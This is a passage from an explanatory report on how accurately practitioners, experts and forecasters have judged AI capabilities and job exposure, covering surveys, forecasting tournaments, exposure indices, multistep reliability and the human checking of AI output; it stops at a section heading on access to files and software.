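People's trust in an AI depends partly on whether its mistakes look like ones a person would make. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, a reply about where to install the seat is useless, but a reply about baby food is also strange. Parents who saw the strange answers trusted Dewey less, and only 39% of them asked for a link to it, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones. Yet most of Dewey's answers were very good. Very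 few parents went on to use it, about six (1.3%) of those who saw the strange answers and about 15 (3.3%) of the others.

Other experiments have found the reverse of algorithm aversion. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarizes eight experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore, in which ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Researchers had wrongly expected people to distrust an algorithm's predictions about romantic attraction. But the preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experts tended to ignore the algorithm's advice.

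These findings are compatible. Most people trust a machine until they see it fail or it contradicts their own judgment. Practitioners who try AI on their own work will quickly experience both, so they are especially likely to give up on it.

Someone who gives up on AI after a bad mistake won't notice when a later version stops making it. This is probably why some practitioners' opinions are out of date, but hour-long experiments can't measure how long an opinion lasts. General statements about AI also become outdated. Autor's remark in February 2024 that AI is "not trustworthy with facts and numbers" was reasonable then, but by late 2025 GPT-5 made few such errors in OpenAI's test of professional work.

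Even recent experience with AI does not reliably prevent these misjudgments. Most of the recruiters in the Philippine trial had already evaluated the AI's interviews when they underrated the AI, and the developers in METR's study overrated tools they had just used.

### Who knows the job, and who knows the technology?

AI experts may underestimate a job because they have never done it, while practitioners may not know what the newest systems can do. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, thinks people see the complexity of their own field and forget that other fields are just as complex. In *Predicting AI job exposure* (May 2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans describes someone who sees AI produce slides or a legal draft and decides that consultants and law firms are finished. Evans writes that clients get slides from a consulting firm but are paying for something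 else.

For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues asked 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts about the same 844 computer-based tasks between January and May 2025. Workers rated how much they would like AI to do tasks from their own occupations, and how much collaboration between person and AI each task would need, from 1 (none) to 5 (essential). The experts used the same scales to rate what the technology of the time could do.

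Workers and experts gave the same collaboration rating to only 26.9% of the tasks. Random choices among the five levels would match 20% of the time. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts on 47.5% of tasks and less on about a quarter.

Some of this disagreement comes from the experts, whose agreement with one another on this scale was 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The workers' answers are also hard to interpret. Shao and colleagues treat them as the level of involvement workers want, but the question asked how much the task would need. A worker who answered 5 might have thought that AI would fail or wanted to keep the task.

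Nobody had AI do the tasks, so the study can't show which group was right. Other evidence suggests the experts sometimes overrated AI. The tasks they most often said AI could do entirely by itself were those of computer programmers, but at about the same time, METR's trial found that AI was slowing experienced developers down.

METR's trial is more informative because it compared both the developers' and the machine learning experts' forecasts with a measured result. The developers' forecasts were less wrong, so knowing the projects seems to have helped a little. But the developers knew both the work and the tools and still didn't expect a slowdown, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

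Workers and developers also disagree about what makes a tool good. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about the same 171 tasks. Developers said they would design AI to be polite, strict and imaginative, while workers wanted it to be straightforward, tolerant and practical. Most of these developers worked in software, data and IT, and few are likely to have designed leading AI models. The survey covered preferences, not what AI can do, but a developer who doesn't know what workers value could easily overrate a tool that is good at something workers don't want.

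### Pride, fear and money

Practitioners have reasons to hope that AI can't do their work, while companies that sell AI have an incentive to claim otherwise. In Shao and colleagues' survey, workers were less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) or tasks whose automation might put them out of work (−0.22). Both correlations are weak, and the survey may have inflated them by having people think about enjoyment and job security just before they answered. In arts, design and media, workers favored automating only 17.1% of tasks. One said AI should make the workflow less tedious, but with "No content creation."

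Ranjit and colleagues found that the tasks most exposed to AI tend to be the ones workers associate with creativity, happiness and freedom. If enjoying a task makes people underrate AI's ability to do it, they will underrate AI most on tasks where it is strong.

Workers may also override an algorithm to look skilled. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) describes a mathematical model in which workers combine an algorithm's forecast with their own information. Less skilled workers would do best to follow the algorithm, but doing so would suggest that they have nothing to add, so they sometimes override it. This could happen even if every worker knew exactly how good the algorithm was. The model shows that such behavior would be rational, but it contains no data on whether people behave this way.

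OpenAI benefits from having announced a speed for AI that left out the time spent checking its output. This makes it easy to suspect a commercial motive, but one would be hard to prove, because OpenAI's staff may have thought people wanted to know the model's own speed.

Self-interest can't explain many of these misjudgments. Workers wanted AI to take over 46.1% of the tasks in Shao and colleagues' survey, even after considering the effect on their jobs. The economists who predicted a large time saving in METR's trial had no obvious reason to favor AI.

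### Copying the method and remembering the hard cases

Autor writes that before the Industrial Revolution, a blacksmith who made two muskets from one design filed each part by hand, so no part of one would fit the other. Factories divided the work into simple steps and made identical parts, instead of building a machine that filed like a blacksmith. A blacksmith who said that no machine could fit parts as he did might have been right, but he would still have lost his trade.

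People still find it hard to foresee a new process. Evans worked in the mobile phone industry in the 2000s, when everyone was discussing what phones could do with location data. He recalls that people might have suggested more efficient taxi dispatch, but nobody imagined anything like Uber. The AI interviewer may be another small example, because it seems to have done well by asking everyone similar questions rather than by matching a good recruiter's intuition.

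People selected these stories after they knew the outcome. A different process can also produce a worse result. When Alibaba's AI agent handled customers alone, it seemed to solve their problems about as often as people did, but customers liked the service less.

Practitioners may also judge AI by their hardest cases, because a strange and difficult case is easier to remember than 50 ordinary ones. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists related reasons for distrusting algorithms: people want perfect predictions, and they think algorithms ignore individual circumstances. Neither reason shows that remembering hard cases causes the distrust. Yu and colleagues' participants erred in the opposite direction, expecting large savings from AI on both easy and harder tasks.

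Judging AI by the hard cases can be reasonable, because those cases may take up much of the working time. Suppose a support agent deals with 95 simple complaints that take five minutes each and five harder ones that take an hour each. If AI can handle only the simple ones, it can handle 95% of the complaints, but the other five take up 39% of the agent's time. An agent who says "AI can't do my job" with those five in mind is wrong about most complaints, though AI still can't do a large part of the work.

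### Can a list of tasks describe a job?

Exposure ratings are meant to avoid such personal biases by rating every task the same way. Evans thinks this is mostly impossible, partly because of how jobs change. Companies spent a century automating accounting, yet the number of accountants kept growing. A local monopoly on classified ads paid for American newspapers, but no list of a journalist's tasks would have included selling ads. The internet destroyed that monopoly, though it barely changed what makes a good journalist.

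He also doubts that anyone can write down what a job consists of. He compares O\*NET's descriptions to failed attempts to write explicit rules for computers to recognize a cat. For example, O\*NET treats running a family trust and running a desk at a quantitative hedge fund as comparable jobs. Polanyi's paradox applies again here, but it limits the person rating the job rather than the machine. AI learned to recognize cats although nobody could write the rules, so it may also be able to automate a job that nobody can describe.

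The defense of ratings is that they are right on average. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had three AI models score about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on properties such as how much training data exists and how much tacit knowledge the task needs. The scores had a correlation of 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, who had asked a quite different question. Schaal also cites a study of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in which the 2023 ratings had a correlation of more than 0.7 with actual use. The ratings therefore account for about half of the variation in use, which is far better than guessing.

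Agreement between ratings is weaker evidence than agreement with use, because the same wording can mislead two AI models. One of Schaal's models gave high scores to all kinds of technicians, including those in pharmacy and forestry, apparently because of the job title. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and the human raters in the 2023 study agreed only 66% of the time. Schaal's index was also negatively correlated with three well-known indices from before ChatGPT, including Frey and Osborne's. If the newer ratings are right, the older indices tended to give lower scores to the jobs more exposed to language models.

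Evans answers this defense by saying that nobody knows whether the exceptions are bigger than the rule. He is right about employment, since a rating contains no information about demand, competitors or who pays for the work. But his examples are weak evidence against using ratings to predict where people will use a chatbot, and the Copilot data suggest that ratings predict this fairly well.

Showing people finished work can fix part of his complaint about descriptions. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) turned 6,648 O\*NET tasks into 12,078 assignments and had five AI models, from a pool of 41, complete each one. People with experience of the job confirmed that the assignments were realistic, then rated the results from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge them. They needed to know what good work looks like, but not how AI works. The method still leaves out work that nobody can put into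 a written assignment. It also can't show where AI does better than expected on the tasks that seemed least promising, because the researchers had GPT-4 remove any task on which it estimated a time saving of less than 10%.

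## Did forecasters foresee how fast AI would improve?

Most opinions about what AI can do in a job don't include a date, so nobody can score them. Several surveys and tournaments have collected dated predictions, mostly from AI experts, skilled forecasters and interested members of the public. These people usually predicted AI's test scores rather than what would happen to a job. Their record is therefore good evidence of how well people foresee AI's capabilities, but only indirect evidence of how well recruiters or lawyers foresee what AI will do in their own jobs.

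### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants included superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, and experts on subjects such as AI and climate change. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively.

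By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that later occurred:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
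| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

One event with a forecast probability of 2.3% is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because about one in 43 such events should happen. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they weren't independent. Better language models raised all the scores together, so each group made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the probability of all four would have been one in 500 by the experts' forecasts and one in 30,000 by the superforecasters'.

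The participants overestimated progress in some technologies, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A person who carefully estimates a 4% chance of a disaster will usually score slightly worse than a rule that puts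 the chance at zero.

This result does not justify assuming that AI will not improve. It covers weapons and energy as well as AI, and a forecast of no change would have been wrong about all four results in the table.

The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat predicting no change, but none that it beat extending the trend. Pooling forecasts helps because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate, so it can't remove an error that most people share. If three forecasters expect scores of 40%, 50% and 60% and the result is 80%, the median is still 30 points too low.

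### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about future milestones since 2016. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 of them, up from 738 the year before. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Changes between surveys therefore mostly reflect changes in opinion or in who answered.

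Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that the combined forecasts gave AI at least a 50% chance of reaching several milestones by 2028. Two of these are programming tasks: building from scratch a website that processes payments, and downloading a language model and training it further without human help.

AI has probably reached the second. METR's RE-Bench test has seven machine learning problems, including one that involves training the language model GPT-2 further. By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored above the human experts' baseline on average, although it attempted only five of the seven. The website is harder to score because the result depends on the standard. A site that takes a payment in a demonstration may not be secure enough for a shop to use.

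Even if both milestones arrived two years early, that would not show the forecasts were wrong. Someone who gives each of many events a 50% chance of happening by 2028 should expect about half of them to happen by then. Only a long list of milestones, nearly all of them early, would show that the researchers underestimated the pace of progress.

The same researchers' long-range forecasts look much less reliable. In the 2023 survey, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. A year earlier, the date had been 2060. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, but if one product can move a forecast by 13 years, the original date could not have had much evidence behind it.

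The answers also depended on the wording. The researchers gave a 50% chance that all human occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, 69 years later than their date for machines doing every task better than people. Yet a machine that could do every task better could presumably do every job. Some researchers may have been thinking of jobs where people want a human, but AI experts seem no better than anyone else at distinguishing tasks from jobs.

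Forecasters were furthest off on mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI Impacts asked over 1,000 researchers in December 2024 when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the famous Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most people, had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

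### A better record over one year

AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, ran a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
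| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known result was 66.3%, but a later correction widened the error to almost 13 points.

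Cybench was the clearest miss. Some participants didn't extend the existing trend, pointing out that the benchmark's tasks were hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. Trying to predict companies' behavior as well as AI's ability made their forecasts worse.

The forecasters underestimated revenue even more. The median participant expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together to reach $16 billion in annualized revenue (the current rate of sales extended over a full year). The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

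The survey gave participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. So the old figure explains only about $3 billion of the $14 billion gap, and the rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold.

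The same people overestimated how much the public would worry. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

The makeup of the group may explain some of its success in forecasting test scores. AI Digest found participants mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People like this follow new models closely and are unlikely to assume that progress will stop.

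But participants who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so optimism in itself didn't make them accurate. Having to look only one year ahead, with recent scores to start from, probably mattered more. OpenAI had also just announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7%. People who answered after hearing about o3 had already seen much of the year's progress. The tournament's participants, by contrast, had to look almost three years ahead and didn't yet know about ChatGPT.

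### A panel overtaken within weeks

Even short-term forecasts can be poor, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows. The Forecasting Research Institute started this monthly survey in June 2025 with over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include leading computer scientists and economists, staff of AI companies, and policy researchers, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

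In November and December 2025, the panel predicted the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

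However, a reader commented on the report that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more problems than those models had solved collectively. The experts were still wrong about the score, but AI had improved less than the score suggests.

The panel underestimated progress on a larger test too. METR estimated that in April 2026 the best model had an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. The panel's median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of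 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts' short-term and long-term answers are also hard to reconcile. They forecast growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, which means a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight-hour tasks around September 2027, yet the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may not have compared their answers. Superforecasters, the more cautious group in 2022, said 2028.

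By mid-2026, the panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact only slightly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its members rated on a ten-point scale how important AI would be by 2040. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among members who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

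A small revision could be sensible, since a model can do well on a programming test without changing the economy much. It could also mean that the panel was slow to learn from its errors. The accuracy of its forecasts for 2030 and 2040 will help show which explanation is right.

The panel offers some evidence on who underestimates AI progress. Economists, computer scientists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry gave similar forecasts, contrary to the common view that economists are skeptical and engineers excited. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. Most practitioners are closer to the public than to the experts, which suggests that they too will tend to expect less progress, although members of the public were not forecasting their own jobs.

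The institute asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average expert answered 23%. The first report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. That is a different claim, because someone could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and also certain that those panelists will be wrong. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

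### Who expected too much?

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and reaching superhuman ability within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored their own scenario's numerical predictions and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, progress the scenario expected in 12 months would take about 18. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%.

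Their error on SWE-bench Verified resembled that of the AI Digest participants. They expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Even they slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion when it reached about $20 billion.

Todd argues that leaders of AI companies were also too optimistic, but only slightly. He thinks someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. That fits Dario Amodei's forecast about AI-written code, but not Elon Musk's December 2024 claim that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In 2025, the best AI agents still failed almost all of the freelance projects in one test.

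Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he has a reason to find that the skeptics did worst. But he also counts his own wrong forecasts, and the tournament and the panel both support his main point that experts and superforecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### How long does "AI fails at this" stay true?

That test is the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

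A freelancer who said in October 2025 that AI couldn't do projects like hers was right about 39 projects out of 40. By November 2026, AI could do two in five. Her claim was accurate when she made it but became outdated in about a year, and she would have had no reason to notice unless she had tried AI again.

Progress on shorter written tasks was slower. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from MIT FutureTech, tested AI on assignments based on O\*NET tasks. GPT-5 wrote each assignment in about 150 words and included all the necessary information. The models answered in at most 700 words. The study's July 2026 version covers more than 60,000 ratings by Americans with at least six months of experience in the occupation, who were not told that AI had written the answers. A score of 7 out of 9 meant that a manager would accept the answer without changes.

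In the second quarter of 2024, the best models reached that standard on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Five quarters later, they reached it on more than 70%. Extending the trend to 2030 gives these figures:

| Standard | Answers that met it, all models together | Projection for the best models in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough to use without changes | 60% | 88–97% |
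| As good as an average worker's | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker's | 27% | 78–91% |

The title contrasts two ways AI could improve. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from almost always failing at a group of tasks to almost always succeeding. In a rising tide, it gets somewhat better at everything. The study supports the rising tide, because longer tasks were only slightly harder for AI. If AI succeeds at 60% of tasks of a given length, its success rate is 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that take ten times as long.

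The same progress can therefore look fast or slow, depending on the measure. The length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, while the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Both figures are correct. When task length has little effect on success, a small improvement in quality lets a model go from one-hour tasks to much longer ones at the same success rate. A manager deciding whether to rely on AI would learn more from the failure rate, which is also the kind of measure the researchers prefer.

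The results on freelance projects look more like a wave. In the text study, the best models went from three successes for every two failures to seven for every three, so their odds of success rose about 1.6-fold in 15 months. On the *Remote Labor Index*, the odds rose about 27-fold in 13 months. Its projects require an agent to work with files and software over many steps, and one mistake can ruin the result, so greater reliability at each step may have helped far more than in a short written answer. The text study also covers only models released by August 2025, and progress may have sped up since.

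The study's projection applies only to the 63% of O\*NET's tasks that passed GPT-4's check for likely time savings. The assignments also leave out looking for missing information, using software and talking repeatedly with other people. Success rates ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69% for installation and repair tasks. The 69% doesn't show whether AI can fix a boiler, because the study included only the written parts of such jobs.

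The researchers describe their projection as an upper bound. They think larger models may become too expensive, better chips may run into physical limits, and improvements in training methods may be slowing. Even at a 90% success rate, a manager would reject one answer in ten, and someone would have to find it.

### Which forecasting methods worked?

Extending a trend has worked best for test scores, but only on the right scale. A test score can't rise above 100%, so it usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. The text study uses such a curve for its projection. On this curve the odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), grow by the same factor each year. The table compares a score that starts at 2% and whose odds double every year with a forecast that adds the first year's gain every year.

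| Years later | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds double every year | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| First year's gain repeated | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% |

The forecasts are nearly the same for the first two years but differ by 43 points after six. Todd says this mistake is one reason his own forecasts were too low. He hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. In August 2025, he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, but it was 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the panel's experts had expected AI to master that test even by the end of 2030.

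Forecasters also have to decide which trend to extend. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. These figures were reasonable at the time but turned out too low. Extending the faster trend would have been more accurate, but doing so would be badly wrong in a year when progress slowed.

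Faults in a test start to matter when scores approach the maximum. Some participants in the AI Digest survey expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to keep rising steeply toward 90%. Epoch AI later found that 87% of the problems had ever been solved by any model it tested, so a forecast of 88% for a single model was higher than the combined total for all those models. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions explain the whole shortfall and thinks some of it may be chance.

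A correct forecast of test scores may still be a poor guide to usefulness. Machine learning experts expected AI to save METR's developers a lot of time in early 2025, but it slowed them down. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people who forecast AI well did so mostly by taking steady trends in capability seriously, and that this method works much worse for politics, the economy and culture. In an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots and then agents, but was mostly wrong about politics and culture.

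Revenue fits this argument poorly, because it is an economic result and forecasters still underestimated it. The panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but according to Todd, the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Companies record revenue often and precisely, so forecasters can extend the trend, though most assumed it would flatten. Nobody has a comparable series for how many billing complaints or contracts AI handles from start to finish.

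AI systems can now do some of this forecasting themselves. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its test. That makes good forecasts cheaper, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that researchers still need to learn how well this success carries over to other kinds of question, such as conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens first. PSG's recruiters had to make a forecast like this when they predicted whether applicants would stay longer if an AI interviewed them.

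## Why does use lag behind what AI can do?

Forecasters can be right about what AI will be able to do and still misjudge when companies will use it. Some firms handed much of their customer support or programming to AI within months, but most use it for a few tasks or not at all. Anthropic's economists have tried to measure the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for, and surveys, interviews and tests give some idea of its causes.

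### How much of the feasible work does AI do?

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a measure they call observed exposure. Unlike earlier exposure ratings, it counts a task only if there is evidence that people use Anthropic's Claude for it. They calculate it as follows:

1. They start with O\*NET's tasks for about 800 occupations and keep those that the raters in *GPTs are GPTs* thought a language model could do at least twice as fast, alone or with additional software.
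2. A task counts as covered if it appears often enough in people's work-related use of Claude.
3. A covered task counts in full if Claude does it by itself, and half if Claude assists a person.
4. They average the tasks of each occupation by the working time each one takes, and then average the occupations in each category by employment.

Suppose bookkeepers spend 40% of their time on entries that Claude makes by itself, 30% on letters that Claude helps them draft, and 30% on work that hardly anyone uses Claude for. Their observed exposure is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, even if a language model could speed up everything they do.

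In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could feasibly do 94% of tasks according to the 2023 ratings, but observed exposure is only 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. About 30% of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations with zero observed exposure.

The gap between 94% and 33% exaggerates how much feasible work people do without AI. If programmers used Claude as an assistant for all their tasks, their observed exposure would be only 50%. Work that people do with ChatGPT or another company's product doesn't count at all.

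The data also show that people use Claude mostly where the 2023 raters expected them to. Of the use Anthropic had recorded in four earlier reports, 97% was for tasks the raters had called feasible, and 68% was for tasks they thought a chatbot could speed up without additional software. In the average occupation, the raters had put only about half of tasks in the feasible group and 14% in the chatbot-only group.

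Part of that success was easy, because people can't use a chatbot for physical tasks such as pruning a tree. The 97% also doesn't show whether the raters were right about the tasks they called feasible but for which Anthropic saw no use. AI may be unable to do some of them. And the figure doesn't show that Claude halved the time needed for the tasks people used it for.

The ratings also describe the language models of early 2023, and AI can now do much more. A task that the raters called infeasible can't count toward observed exposure, however many people now use Claude for it.

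One task in the gap is to "authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies." The raters thought a language model could at least halve the time this takes, and Anthropic agrees but had not observed Claude doing it. The writing is simple, but a licensed person generally has to approve a refill, the patient's records are in medical software that an ordinary chatbot can't open, and a mistake could injure someone.

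Anthropic has not published an update to the 33% figure, but in June it compared observed exposure with users' own estimates. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users on what share of their work AI could do entirely by itself. Their estimates were higher than observed exposure but lower than the 2023 ratings. About 30% of these users had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, so the survey doesn't represent the workforce.

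People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. When Anthropic asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, users most often named those that need judgment and knowledge of the situation. Experienced workers may understand the difficulties better, or they may have jobs with more of these tasks.

### Why 95% may not be enough

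A company can't leave a task to AI just because AI usually gets it right. Suppose settling a billing complaint takes ten steps, and AI succeeds at each of them 95% of the time. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

| Success at each step | All 10 steps succeed | All 50 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

To settle 95% of complaints correctly, AI would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time. Raising the success rate at each step from 95% to 99.5% reduces the number of complaints AI fails to settle correctly from 40 in 100 to five, even though the improvement looks small on a test.

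This calculation assumes that errors are random and that nobody corrects them. An AI agent that catches its own mistakes will do better. Errors also tend to cluster on particular tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of tasks in Sierra's banking test on the first try. If its failures were random, it would have passed only about 2% of the tasks four times in a row, but it passed 20.6%, so it largely succeeded and failed on the same tasks each time. This is better than random failure for a company that can tell beforehand which tasks the AI will fail.

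Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026) tested how consistently 18 AI models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

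Much of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Kelly and colleagues based their questions on ones that at least one model had got wrong, so the results probably make AI look less reliable than it is on ordinary easy questions. They used single questions, whereas office work often involves many steps.

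Records of real use suggest that longer tasks are harder for AI. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. According to Anthropic, Claude was used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36% in data from January 2025, but neither figure accounts for how often Claude succeeded. The increase is also partly automatic, because the 49% combines several reports and includes any task that appeared in at least one of them.

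### Who checks the work?

When AI occasionally makes mistakes that could do serious harm if missed, someone has to check its output, and people can read only so much. Anthropic's staff are an extreme example. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

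Employees don't read everything their agents produce. They have begun building tools that show them what their agents are doing, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work." The agents also spend time waiting for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that 80% of the delays in Anthropic employees' sessions with Claude happen because an agent needs a person's input.

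Little output is lost when an agent waits an hour while its user does something more valuable, so the 80% doesn't measure how much output Anthropic loses. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, so checking limits the gain but doesn't cancel it, at least at a company whose employees know AI unusually well.

There is less evidence on law and liability. Anthropic lists legal constraints among the likely reasons for the gap but doesn't measure their effect. The effect is easy to see in driving, where California's order kept Waymo's cars off freeways they had already been using. Professionals who are liable for what they sign also have a reason to check all of the AI's work, even when it makes fewer mistakes than they do.

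### Access to files and software

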